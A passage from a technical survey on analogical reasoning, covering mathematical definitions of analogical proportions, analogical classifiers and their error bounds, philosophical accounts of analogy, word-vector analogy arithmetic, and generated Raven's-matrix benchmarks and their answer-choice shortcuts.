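Power 1 gives the arithmetic mean and power −1 the harmonic mean. The formula doesn't work for p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, √(xy), so that is the definition of M₀. Lepage and Couceiro then define a proportion in power p as one in which the outer terms have the same mean as the inner terms:

a:b::c:d holds in power p when Mₚ(a, d) = Mₚ(b, c)

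With p = 1, 2:4::6:8 holds because the mean of the outer terms, 2 and 8, and the mean of the inner terms, 4 and 6, are both 5. With p = 0, 1:2::4:8 holds because both means are √8, or about 2.83. The same analogy fails with p = 1, where the means are 4.5 and 3. The definition satisfies all three postulates because swapping the two inner terms doesn't change their mean.

Lepage and Couceiro prove that if a, b, c and d are positive and in increasing order, there is exactly one power p in which they form a proportion. Such a power exists because, as p runs from very negative to very positive, the mean of the outer terms climbs from nearly a to nearly d, while the mean of the inner terms stays between b and c. The two means must therefore be equal at some value of p, which for 2:3.5::4.5:5 is about 3.06.

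If any four increasing numbers form a proportion in some power, then finding one is not evidence of a meaningful pattern. The definition is informative only if someone fixes p in advance or if several proportions share the same p. Some orderings still fail in every power. For example, 2:6::8:4 fails because any mean of 2 and 4 is at most 4, while any mean of 6 and 8 is at least 6.

Once p is fixed, equations are simple to solve. For 2:4::3:x, x is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 in power 1 and 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 in power 0. Some equations have no positive solution. For example, 8:2::3:x in power 1 gives x = −3.

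### Proportions between probabilities

Prade and Richard (2026) extend proportions to probability distributions, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. They apply the arithmetic rule to each outcome separately. For three outcomes with a = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), b = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and c = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), adding b to c and subtracting a gives d = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The probabilities in a, b and c each add up to 1, so the numbers in d do too, but d isn't always a distribution. With a = (0.7, 0.3), b = (0.3, 0.7) and c = (0.2, 0.8), the rule gives d = (−0.2, 1.2), and probabilities can't be negative or greater than 1.

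Ratios work less well, because the resulting probabilities often don't add up to 1. In two of Prade and Richard's examples, they add up to about 0.992 and 1.117. Requiring equal differences and equal ratios together solves this problem, but it allows only the patterns for unordered categories, in which each probability in d is the same as the one in b or c. This is because two numbers are fixed by their sum and product, so for each outcome the probabilities in a and d must be the same two numbers as those in b and c.

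Prade and Richard also tested whether groups of people that form a proportion have distributions that form one too, using MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings from 1 to 5. In one of their proportions, men aged 25 to 34 are to women aged 25 to 34 as men aged 35 to 44 are to women aged 35 to 44. They compared the four groups' rating distributions using a version of analogical dissimilarity that averages over the five possible ratings and divides by two. With five ratings, this score is 0 for a perfect proportion and can't exceed 0.4. The four groups scored 0.0134. A similar comparison of educators and executives in the same two age groups did much worse, at 0.1377, about a third of the maximum.

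In data on US traffic accidents, they found a score of 0.0141 comparing the severity of daytime and night-time accidents in the Eastern and Pacific time zones. They conclude that the pattern usually holds when the groups are large enough, though they can't yet explain why. But low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because if all four groups rate films in much the same way, the dissimilarity will be small whether or not the groups form an analogy. A comparison with groups that don't form a proportion would show how much the analogy contributes to the low scores.

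### Antić's algebraic account

*Analogical Proportions* (Antić, 2020) starts from transformations instead of postulates. To solve a:b::c:x, one first chooses the available operations, such as addition or multiplication, and then lists the rules that use them to turn a into b. If a is 2 and b is 4, these rules might include z → z + 2, z → z + z and z → z × z. A candidate d is a solution if at least one of the listed rules also turns c into d, and no other candidate fits all the same rules and more. The same test must also succeed when each pair is reversed (b:a::d:c) and when the two pairs are swapped (c:d::a:b).

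With these rules, 2:4::3:x has at least three solutions: 5 by adding two, 6 by doubling and 9 by squaring. A proportion can also link different domains. If multiplying words means writing one after the other, the square of "ab" is "abab", so 2:4::ab:abab holds. The arithmetic rule can't handle this case because it compares differences, and words can't be subtracted. Antić compares his approach to Gentner's structure-mapping theory. He proves that if two domains match perfectly, element by element and operation by operation, then any a and b in one domain form a proportion with their counterparts in the other.

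The price is that several familiar properties no longer hold in general.

| Property | Statement | In Antić's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | a:b::a:b | kept |
| Symmetry | if a:b::c:d, then c:d::a:b | kept |
| Inner symmetry | if a:b::c:d, then b:a::d:c | kept |
| Inner reflexivity | a:a::c:c | kept |
| Determinism | if a:b::a:x, then x = b | kept only for a = b |
| Strong inner reflexivity | if a:a::c:x, then x = c | dropped |
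| Central permutation | if a:b::c:d, then a:c::b:d | dropped |
| Transitivity | if a:b::c:d and c:d::e:f, then a:b::e:f | dropped |

Some of these losses look reasonable in numerical examples. Squaring turns 1 into 1 and 3 into 9, so the definition accepts 1:1::3:9, which violates strong inner reflexivity. Transitivity fails because one pair can match two others for different reasons. If both addition and multiplication are available, 3:6::2:4 holds by doubling and 2:4::3:9 holds by squaring, but 3:6::3:9 fails because 6 completes 3:6::3:x better than 9 does.

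The argument against central permutation is less convincing. Antić's definition counts two pairs as alike by default if no informative rule links a to b or c to d, in either direction. For example, if the only road between four towns is a one-way road from a to c, then a:b::c:d holds by default, because no road links a to b or c to d. Swapping b and c gives a:c::b:d, which fails because a road leads from a to c but none leads from b to d. Both of the counterexamples in *Analogical Proportions* depend on this default, so someone who doesn't think that two unrelated pairs are analogous can reject them. The sisters and cousins example doesn't have this weakness, because motherhood links both of the original pairs.

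Antić's account also allows too many solutions. The natural answer to 2:0::3:x is 1, by subtracting 2, but Antić shows that 1,000 is also a solution. The rule is z + 5 → 1000z + 3000, which turns 2 into 0 when z is −3 and 3 into 1,000 when z is −2. Antić regards such unexpected solutions as a sign of creativity. But replacing 1000 and 3000 with k and 3k makes any non-zero whole number k a solution, and nothing in the definition favors 1. A preference for simple rules could be added, but it would have to come from outside the definition.

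Later versions of the account keep its main features. *Logic-based analogical proportions* (2024) restates it in first-order logic, where central permutation fails again, and in *Similarity-based analogical proportions* (2024) even a:a::c:c can fail. *Set-like operations on propositional logic programs* (2026) uses it to derive new computer programs from known ones by analogy. For zeros and ones, the account agrees with Klein's model if negation is among the available operations, and with the minimal model if only the constants 0 and 1 are available. Central permutation holds in both cases. In 2020, Antić left open whether it also holds for words, the domain for which the linguist Yves Lepage had proposed it as an axiom.

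## When does analogical inference give the right answer?

Solving an equation such as dog:puppy::cat:x gives a description of an unknown item. More often we have the item but lack one fact about it, such as whether a patient will react badly to a treatment. This fact is the item's *label*, written f(x) for an item x. The *analogical inference principle* is that if a:b::c:d holds for every known attribute, then f(a):f(b)::f(c):f(d) holds too. Someone who knows the labels of a, b and c can therefore solve f(a):f(b)::f(c):y and take y as the label of d.

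The definition of a proportion doesn't guarantee this, and Cunha and colleagues call it "a rather bold inference". Suppose patients can take drug A, drug B, both or neither, where 1 means taking a drug and 0 means not taking it. The patients (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) then form a proportion, because 0:0::1:1 holds for drug A and 0:1::0:1 holds for drug B. The table shows what the principle predicts about the fourth patient for three imaginary side effects.

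| Patient | Drug A | Drug B | Drowsiness | Rash | Abnormal blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d, true label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d, prediction in the minimal model | | | 1 | 0 | none |
| d, prediction in Klein's model | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Drug A causes drowsiness and drug B has no effect on it, so the label for drowsiness is the same as the first input. The equation 0:0::1:y gives 1, which is right. The rash appears only in patients who take both drugs, so its label is the logical AND of the inputs. The equation 0:0::0:y wrongly gives 0, and a doctor who relied on it would miss the interaction.

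If drug A raises blood pressure and drug B lowers it by the same amount, blood pressure is abnormal only in patients who take exactly one of them. Logicians call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or". With 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal, predicting the result for a patient who takes both drugs means solving 0:1::1:y. This equation has no solution in the minimal model, which therefore makes no prediction. Klein's looser model gives 0, which is correct because the two effects cancel.

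### From one triple to a classifier

A *classifier* is a program that assigns labels to items. Couceiro, Hug and colleagues (2017), in *Analogy-preserving Functions*, describe one that starts from a sample of labelled items and works as follows:

1. Take three items a, b and c from the sample.
2. Look for an item x outside the sample that completes a:b::c:x on every attribute.
3. Solve f(a):f(b)::f(c):y. If there is a solution, count it as a vote for the label of x. If not, discard the triple.
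4. Repeat for every triple, then give each x the label with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

An item stays unlabelled if no triple of examples forms an analogy with it. The number of triples grows with the cube of the sample size, so a thousand examples give a billion triples. Bounhas and colleagues note that requiring c to be similar to d saves time without making the results worse.

A simpler method, *nearest-neighbour* classification, copies the label of the most similar known item. It does badly on *parity*, a label that is 1 when an odd number of an item's attributes are 1, because the closest possible neighbour differs in one attribute and so always has the opposite label. The analogical rule never gets parity wrong, because it uses how items differ instead of their overall resemblance. For example, the items 0000, 0011 and 1000 have the labels 0, 0 and 1. They form a proportion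 with 1011, and the equation 0:0::1:y correctly gives 1.

### The labels on which the rule never errs

Couceiro and colleagues call a function *analogy-preserving* if the rule makes no mistakes on it, whatever the sample. In other words, whenever a:b::c:d holds and the equation for the labels has a solution, that solution is f(d). They proved that on 0/1 data these are exactly the *affine functions*, which have the form

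f(x₁, …, xₘ) = k₁x₁ + … + kₘxₘ + k₀ (modulo 2)

where every k is 0 or 1. An affine function adds up some of the inputs, possibly adds 1, and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. Changing a particular input therefore either always changes the label or never does, whatever the other inputs are. Drowsiness and abnormal blood pressure are affine in the drug example. The rash isn't, because drug B matters only to patients who also take drug A.

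One half of the proof shows that if f is affine, any label predicted by analogy is correct. In both the minimal model and Klein's, a proportion on 0/1 attributes implies that d = a + b + c modulo 2. Likewise, when the equation for the labels has a solution, that solution is f(a) + f(b) + f(c) modulo 2. If f is affine, this sum equals f(a + b + c), which is f(d), because adding the constant k₀ three times modulo 2 is the same as adding it once.

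The other half shows that every other function causes a mistake somewhere. Any function on 0/1 inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum, modulo 2, of products of inputs. For instance, AND is x₁x₂ and OR is x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂. If the function isn't affine, its formula contains a product of at least two inputs. One can then fix all but two inputs so that the product of the remaining two stays in the formula. Of the four combinations of these two inputs, one has a different label from the other three. When d is that combination, the rule wrongly predicts the label shared by the other three.

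Affine functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. They make up eight of the 16 possible functions with two inputs, but only 32 of 65,536 with four. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that analogical inference will produce a prediction, as the blood pressure example shows.

Both models have the same safe functions, but other definitions of a proportion may give different ones. In *Galois Theory for Analogical Classifiers*, Couceiro and Lehtonen (2022) work out which functions are safe for each pair of Boolean definitions, one for the attributes and one for the label.

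### Labels that are nearly affine

Real labels are seldom exactly affine, so Couceiro and colleagues also tested how quickly the rule loses accuracy as labels depart from an affine function. They started with the parity of eight inputs and flipped each label with probability ε. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent at ε = 0 to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, at ε between 0.3 and 0.4.

They then tested the classifier on the Monk's problems, three standard benchmarks that are far from affine, and gave it the labels of a random 30 per cent of the items.

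| Problem | Correct votes, minimal model | Correct labels, minimal model | Correct votes, Klein's model | Correct labels, Klein's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 | 73% | 96% | 62% | 96% |
| Monk 2 | 69% | 96% | 60% | 84% |
| Monk 3 | 87% | 98% | 77% | 95% |

Many individual votes were wrong, but the majority was usually right. The minimal model also did better than Klein's, even though both are safe on the same functions. Couceiro and colleagues suggest that this is because Klein's model ignores the direction of a change.

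Voting doesn't always help this much. Bounhas and colleagues got only 71 per cent on Monk 2 when they let every triple vote. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the earlier test recoded each attribute as several 0/1 attributes. Bounhas and colleagues then treated each pair (a, b) as a rule that a certain change in the attributes either changes the label or leaves it alone. They measured each rule's reliability on the training data and let only the most "competent" pairs vote, and accuracy on Monk 2 rose to 100 per cent.

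Couceiro, Hug and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior of Analogical Inference w.r.t. Boolean Functions*, tried to turn such observations into a guarantee. They call a function ε-close to affine if some affine function gives the same label to all items except a fraction ε, the exceptions. A prediction involves four items and can be wrong only if at least one of them is an exception. If each item has a probability of at most ε of being an exception, the prediction has a probability of at most 4ε of being wrong.

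That argument concerns a single set of four items, but published versions of the bound differ. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, the 4ε limit applies to the probability of "a wrong prediction". The proposition in the paper is much stronger, because it applies the same limit to the probability that, if we pick a sample at random, the classifier makes *any* mistake on the items it labels. Couceiro and Lehtonen instead describe the result as a limit on the average error rate.

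Cunha and colleagues disproved the version about any mistake. Their function has four inputs and equals 1 only for the item 1111. It differs from the constant function 0, which is affine, on one item out of 16, so ε = 1/16 and, under that version, the probability of any mistake should be at most 0.25. If the sample leaves out 1111 but contains three items that form a proportion with it, all the sample's labels are 0, so the classifier wrongly predicts 0 for 1111. Cunha and colleagues checked all 32,768 samples without 1111 by computer and found that this happens often enough to make the probability of a mistake at least 0.42.

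The original proof fails because a sample contains many triples and a mistake on any item counts, so one exception can cause mistakes in a large share of samples. The problem gets worse with more inputs. For a function of eight inputs that equals 1 only for 11111111, the bound puts the probability of a mistake below 0.02. The actual probability is close to 0.5, because half of all samples leave that item out and nearly all of those contain a triple that gives the wrong value for it.

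The 2018 paper includes a more tolerant version, in which the probability that the classifier mislabels more than a fraction δ of all items is at most 4ε(1 − δ). The same counterexample disproves this version when δ is small. A mistake on 1111 affects 1/16 of the items, or 6.25 per cent. If δ is 5 per cent, the probability of exceeding it is therefore still at least 0.42, while the bound is about 0.24.

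Couceiro and colleagues had reported experiments on eight inputs that appeared to confirm the bound, but the reported values were probably closer to an average error rate than to the probability of at least one mistake. With ε = 0.1, about 26 of the 256 items are exceptions, and a sample of half the items will almost certainly miss some of them. At least one mistake is then nearly certain, yet the reported values were below 0.4. The paper describes them as "the proportion of errors over the 100 experiments", which also suggests an average.

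The counterexample doesn't disprove the claim about average error, because in the samples without 1111 the classifier gets at most one item in 16 wrong. Under extra assumptions about the sample, Cunha and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a fraction 4ε of the votes for an item are wrong. A majority label can be wrong only if at least half of its votes are wrong, so the labels' average error rate is at most 8ε.

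### Predicting numbers

Cunha and colleagues extend the principle to labels that are positive numbers, such as prices, using proportions defined by generalised means. If the proportions compare differences, the predicted label of d is f(b) + f(c) − f(a). When several triples lead to d, the method averages their predictions.

Whether analogical inference gives the right answer depends on the kind of proportion it uses. For example, rectangles measuring 1 × 1, 1 × 2 and 3 × 1 have areas of 1, 2 and 3. For the area of a 3 × 2 rectangle, comparing differences gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, which is wrong, while comparing ratios gives 2 × 3 / 1 = 6, which is right.

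For proportions with power pⱼ for attribute j and power q for the label, all positive, Cunha and colleagues prove that the continuous functions on which the method never errs are

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (k₁x₁^p₁ + … + kₙxₙ^pₙ + k₀)^(1/q)

where no k is negative. If all the powers are 1, this is a weighted sum of the attributes plus a constant. As with affine functions on 0/1 data, each attribute makes its own contribution and no term multiplies two attributes together. Area fails with differences because the effect of extra width depends on the height.

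They also prove a worst-case bound for labels that only roughly fit this form. With q = 1, if the true label is always within δ of a function of this form, every prediction is within 4δ of the true label. Suppose the price of a house is always within £5,000 of a sum of separate contributions from its size, age and location. An analogical prediction can then be wrong by at most £20,000, since each of the four houses adds at most £5,000 to the error.

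A bound on the average error needs stronger assumptions. The sample has to be *regular*, meaning that the same number of triples leads to every item one might want to predict. The triples also mustn't favour items whose labels fit the formula badly. Cunha and colleagues compare regularity to two common assumptions in statistics, smoothness (similar inputs have similar outputs) and density (the examples cover the space evenly). They show that one can relax regularity by using only some of the triples for each item, as long as every item gets the same number. But a finite sample has finitely many triples, and each leads to at most one item, so the average bound can apply only to a finite set of items and not to a continuous range. The worst-case bound doesn't have this limitation, but it covers only the items that the triples reach. Cunha and colleagues leave experiments on real data to future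 work.

### What justifies an argument by analogy?

The guarantees all depend on facts about the label that people who reason by analogy seldom know. A doctor who knew that two drugs never interact could safely predict their joint effect, but the doctor may be trying to find out whether they interact. Philosophers have looked for conditions that take less knowledge to check.

In 1966 Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good analogical inference. The two situations must share observable properties, they must not differ in any essential respect, and the shared properties must be causally connected, in the source situation, to the inferred property. This last requirement, her *causal condition*, excludes arguments from irrelevant similarities, such as inferring that two cars have equally good brakes because they are the same colour.

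The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the causal condition excludes some good arguments too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal objects attract electricity, so he conjectured that they would attract lightning. He knew that the twelve properties and the attraction to points occurred together, but he knew of no causal connection between them. The condition also excludes mathematical analogies, which don't involve causes.

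Some bad arguments also meet the condition. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound and water waves travel through a medium, and that the medium is causally connected to the waves. They inferred that light, which also behaves as a wave, must travel through a medium called the ether. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* uses this example to show that a causal requirement doesn't separate good analogies from bad ones. In the drug example, too, the two drugs together cause the rash, but the analogical prediction is wrong. When the attributes are causes, the theorem requires each one to have the same effect regardless of the other causes. But the attributes don't have to be causes, since a label that merely correlates with them can also be affine.

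Paul Bartha proposed two broader conditions in 2010. *Prior association* requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature one wants to infer. The connection can be a causal link, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. *Potential for generalisation* requires that no known difference between source and target would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

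Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might conjecture that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha advises looking at what the proof about rectangles uses. One proof uses the fact that if two positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. This is also true of three positive numbers. The areas of three adjacent faces of a box add up to half its surface area, so their sum is fixed, and their product is the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three areas are equal, as they are in a cube. This proves the conjecture, because the connection used in the rectangle proof carries over completely to boxes.

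Bartha's conditions come closer than Hesse's to what the affine theorem requires. In the drug example, the known connection is that drug B causes no rash in patients who aren't taking drug A. Potential for generalisation then requires checking whether taking drug A makes a difference, but it excludes only *known* differences. If the drugs interact and nobody suspects it, the argument passes and its conclusion is false. Bartha accepts this because the conditions are meant to identify conjectures worth testing. The theorem gives certainty, but only if there are no interactions, known or unknown.

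Norton argues that the search for general conditions is a mistake, because simple rules allow too many bad arguments and more elaborate ones always leave something to judgement. In his view, a particular fact about the two situations justifies the analogy between them. Galileo's telescope showed him points of light on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the advancing edge of the sunlight. He inferred that they were mountain tops, because mountains on Earth also catch the sun before the land around them. The inference was good because light and shadow work the same way in both places. He also saw dark areas that resembled seas, but the moon has no seas. Both comparisons have the same form, so their form can't explain why only one of them leads to a true conclusion.

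Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists but replies that the fact that would justify an analogy is often what the analogy is meant to help establish. Someone who conjectures that the cube is the best box doesn't yet know that rectangles and boxes obey a common principle, so Norton's account would offer little guidance on whether to take the conjecture seriously. A probabilistic approach may help. Prade and Richard describe an idea that the logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum studied in the 1930s: if one hypothesis implies two conjectures, confirming the first supports the hypothesis and so makes the second more credible. She still had to look for further assumptions that would make this inference valid. Franklin's twelve similarities could likewise support the hypothesis that lightning is electricity, which would lead one to expect that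 points attract lightning.

The theorem about affine functions fits Norton's view, because its rule is certain to be right only where a particular fact holds, namely that the label is affine. The used-car argument needed a weaker assumption, but it worked only for cars that match on every listed attribute. If the label is affine, we can also predict it for an item that differs from all three of the others.

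Whether a label is affine has to be tested empirically. Couceiro and colleagues mention a test that can detect when a function is close to a sum of inputs, but it requires labels for items that the test selects, and a fixed data set may not contain them. Bounhas and colleagues suggest hiding each training example in turn and checking whether the others predict its label. This method is easier, but it only provides evidence about items like those in the training data.

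Even a successful check wouldn't justify comparing the atom to the solar system. The theorem assumes that all four items have the same list of attributes, so it is already clear which attributes correspond. In a far analogy, the solver has to find those correspondences first.

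## Did early neural networks learn relations or shortcuts?

In the proportions discussed so far, a person had chosen the attributes that describe each item, whereas neural networks learn their own. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that the word vectors inside a trained network could complete analogies by simple arithmetic. The best-known example is

vector(king) − vector(man) + vector(woman) ≈ vector(queen)

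To solve a:b::c:x in this way, one computes b − a + c and looks for the word whose vector points in the most similar direction:

x = the word w with the largest cos(w, b − a + c)

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with man = (1, 2), king = (1, 6) and woman = (3, 2). Then king − man + woman = (1 − 1 + 3, 6 − 2 + 2) = (3, 6), and the answer is "queen" if that word's vector is close to (3, 6). Each coordinate forms an arithmetic proportion, since 1:1::3:3 and 2:6::2:6 both have equal differences, and the four points form a parallelogram. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that cognitive scientists had proposed the parallelogram as a model of human analogy long before modern word vectors existed. They found that with these vectors, the model matches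 people's judgements better for some relations than for others.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a method called skip-gram, in which a simple network takes each word in a text and tries to predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The paper also introduces a test of 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories, such as capital cities, plurals and superlatives. An answer counts only if it is exactly the expected word, so a random guess is almost never right. Models later scored between 40 and 75 per cent, although their vectors had not been trained on analogies. Many researchers took this as evidence that the vectors represent a relation as a consistent difference between one word's vector and another's.

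### Leaving out the input words

The method also excludes the three words in the question from its search, a rule that Mikolov and colleagues mention in parentheses. Linzen (2016) tested the method without this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. The nearest word to b − a + c was c itself in 93 per cent of cases and b in another 5 per cent, so the method would usually complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "woman".

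This happens because the step from a to b is often tiny. Suppose the step from "banana" to "bananas" is (0.1, 0.2), "apple" is at (5, 3) and "apples" is at (5.4, 3). Adding the step to "apple" gives (5.1, 3.2), which is closer to "apple" than to "apples". If we rule out "apple", the nearest word left may well be "apples", which is the correct answer. The method would then be right because "apple" and "apples" are close together, even though the actual step between them is (0.4, 0), which points in quite a different direction from the banana step.

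Linzen measured how well this shortcut works by answering every question with the nearest neighbour of c, ignoring a and b. On plurals, this got 70 per cent right, and the full method added only about ten points. Even subtracting the step instead of adding it got 45 per cent. Over all categories, with one set of vectors, the full method scored 60 per cent, the nearest neighbour of c scored 24 per cent, and the word most similar to b and c together scored 31 per cent. The full method beat these simpler methods in every category, so the steps carry some information about relations, but much less than the headline scores suggest.

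Linzen also reversed the questions, and accuracy on US cities fell from 69 to 17 per cent. If the step from cities to states were consistent, the step back should work equally well. One reason for the fall is that many cities share a state. If Los Angeles and San Diego were both exactly one "city-to-state" step from California, they would have the same vector. A reversed question can also have several reasonable answers, but the test accepts only one. Neither reason explains the fall from 90 to 53 per cent on well-known capitals, since each country in that category has one capital.

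Linzen points out that programmers added the rule against answering with a word from the question, so the rule can't be evidence about how the vectors are arranged. Linzen accepts that people also rule out those words, since nobody would answer "woman" to the question about kings. The rule can also block correct answers. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to", which the method can never answer correctly because "white" is already in the question.

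Rogers and colleagues used a harder test, with 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the distance between the words grew. It was about 59 per cent for inflections such as "follow" and "followed", whose vectors tend to be close, but only about 8 per cent for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". They also asked for "remarry" in ten different ways, each time starting from another pair of verbs:

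| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| acquire : reacquire :: marry : x | fiancée |
| tell : retell :: marry : x | betrothed |
| engage : reengage :: marry : x | eloped |
| appear : reappear :: marry : x | marries |
| discover : rediscover :: marry : x | marrying |
| apply : reapply :: marry : x | remarry |

Only the last of these five was right. A person who had noticed the prefix would get all ten right. The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same each time, so the failures must come from the steps, which differ between pairs of verbs.

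The vectors may contain the information even when the score is low. Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that learns from many examples what the words in a class have in common, such as words for women, and then picks the word in that class closest to "king". It did much better, and excluding the input words as answers didn't change its score. But it also did worse when the answer was far from the given word, and it works only for relations whose answers form a recognisable class, which synonyms, for example, do not.

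### Why the arithmetic works when it does

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains the successes with a simplified model of language. In this model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and each attribute independently affects which words appear near it.

For example, suppose "throne" appears near "man" 10 times in a million. If being royal makes "throne" 50 times as likely, it appears near "king" 500 times in a million. If being feminine makes it 0.8 times as likely, it appears near "woman" 8 times and near "queen" 50 × 8 = 400 times. These numbers form a geometric proportion, 10:500::8:400. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, so the logarithms form an arithmetic proportion. The same is true for every other context word. A word's vector is roughly a compressed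 list of these logarithms, and Korchinski and colleagues prove that in their model the compression preserves the parallelogram exactly.

Like the theorem about affine functions, the proof assumes that the attributes' contributions add together. If "queen" also appears in texts about chess or rock music, its contexts are not just those of "woman" plus royalty, so the word vectors don't form an exact parallelogram.

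The model fits several facts about real text. Vectors based on logarithms complete analogies better than vectors based on the raw ratios, as Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia. Earlier research had also removed from the text every pairing that illustrates the relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and found that the analogies still worked. They therefore don't depend on those words appearing together. *Analogies Explained* offers a different account, based on when one group of words paraphrases another, and it too includes error terms for inexact matches.

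On this explanation, word vectors do more than memorise, but they capture differences in attributes rather than relations in Gentner's sense. "Is the capital of" is such a relation, and knowing every attribute that capitals have and countries lack would not be enough to match each capital to its country.

### Raven's matrices by the million

Word-vector analogies used arithmetic that was fixed in advance, so the model didn't have to choose a relation, but a matrix puzzle requires the solver to find the rule. John Raven developed his matrix test in the 1930s for a study of inherited intellectual disability. According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023), he needed puzzles without words because some participants couldn't read and some workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. The standard version has only 60 puzzles, far too few to train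 a neural network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more.

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a set of 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and eight possible answers, so random guessing is right 12.5 per cent of the time. The rules are triples of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter along the rows or columns. Another relation, XOR, puts a shape in the third picture if it is in exactly one of the first two. There are 29 possible triples, and each puzzle uses between one and four of them. Attributes that aren't part of a rule can vary at random as a distraction.

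Standard image-recognition networks did poorly, even on test puzzles of the same kind as the training puzzles. The best of them, ResNet-50, got 42.0 per cent. Barrett and colleagues then built a network called WReN, which scores each possible answer by putting it into the grid, comparing every pair of pictures and adding up the results. It got 62.6 per cent. They also trained a network on the eight answers alone. It got 22.4 per cent, so the answers gave a little information about which one was correct, but far too little to explain WReN's result.

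Generating puzzles lets researchers decide exactly what a network never sees in training. The table compares WReN's accuracy on new puzzles of the kinds it trained on with its accuracy on puzzles that differ from those in a specific way. The last column gives the accuracy of the network that saw only the answers.

| What was new in the test puzzles | WReN, familiar kinds | WReN, test | Answers only, test |
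|---|---|---|---|
| Only the particular pictures | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Sizes and shades in between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% |
| Familiar triples in new pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% |
| Familiar attributes in new pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 12.7% |
| Triples absent from training | 63.4% | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
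| Sizes and shades beyond the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

WReN had some ability to combine rules it already knew. But although it had learned rules about the colour of lines and the size of shapes, it did no better than chance when a rule applied to the colour of shapes. It hadn't learned a general idea of progression that it could apply to any attribute. Barrett and colleagues argue that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

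Some of the drops have less damning explanations. In the training puzzles for that test, the colour of shapes could vary only as a distraction, so the network may have learned to ignore it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the drop on unfamiliar sizes and shades may be a failure of perception, since the rules were the same. They didn't formally compare the network with people. In informal testing, people with a lot of practice scored above 80 per cent, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

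They also trained WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as choose an answer. This helped it to recombine familiar rules, but not to extend them to anything new. Its accuracy rose from 41.9 to 56.3 per cent on familiar triples in new pairs, and from 27.2 to 51.7 per cent on familiar attributes in new pairs. But it stayed at chance, with 13.0 per cent, on rules about the colour of shapes, and fell slightly, to 15.5 per cent, on sizes and shades beyond the familiar range.

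### Choosing the answer without the puzzle

The leak was small in PGM but much larger in RAVEN, another set of generated matrices, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. Each wrong answer in RAVEN was a copy of the right answer with one attribute changed. Suppose the right answer is a large black square. The wrong answers might be a small and a medium black square, a large grey and a large white square, and a large black circle, triangle and pentagon. Of the eight answers, six are large, six are black and five are squares. Choosing the most common value of each attribute therefore gives the right answer without any need to look at the grid.

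Sheng Hu and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2020 and found that networks trained on the answer choices alone could solve most of the puzzles. A high score on RAVEN was therefore no evidence that a network had found the rule. Even a network with access to the whole puzzle could use the shortcut, because the shortcut was easier to learn and training reinforces whatever reduces errors.

I-RAVEN, a repaired version of the puzzles, builds the answers in steps. It starts with the large black square and adds a copy with a different size, say a small black square. It then copies both in a different colour, which makes four, and copies all four with a different shape, which makes eight. Four answers are now large and four small, four are black and four grey, and four are squares and four circles, so counting no longer helps. Networks that saw only the answers dropped to about chance, and some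 of the networks that had done best on the original puzzles lost much of their accuracy. The rules in the grids hadn't changed, so those networks must have earned the lost points largely by using the answer choices.

### Separating relations from objects

Another response was to design networks in which this kind of shortcut is harder to learn. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews designs that pass on only the relations between objects. This restriction is called a *relational bottleneck* in the paper.

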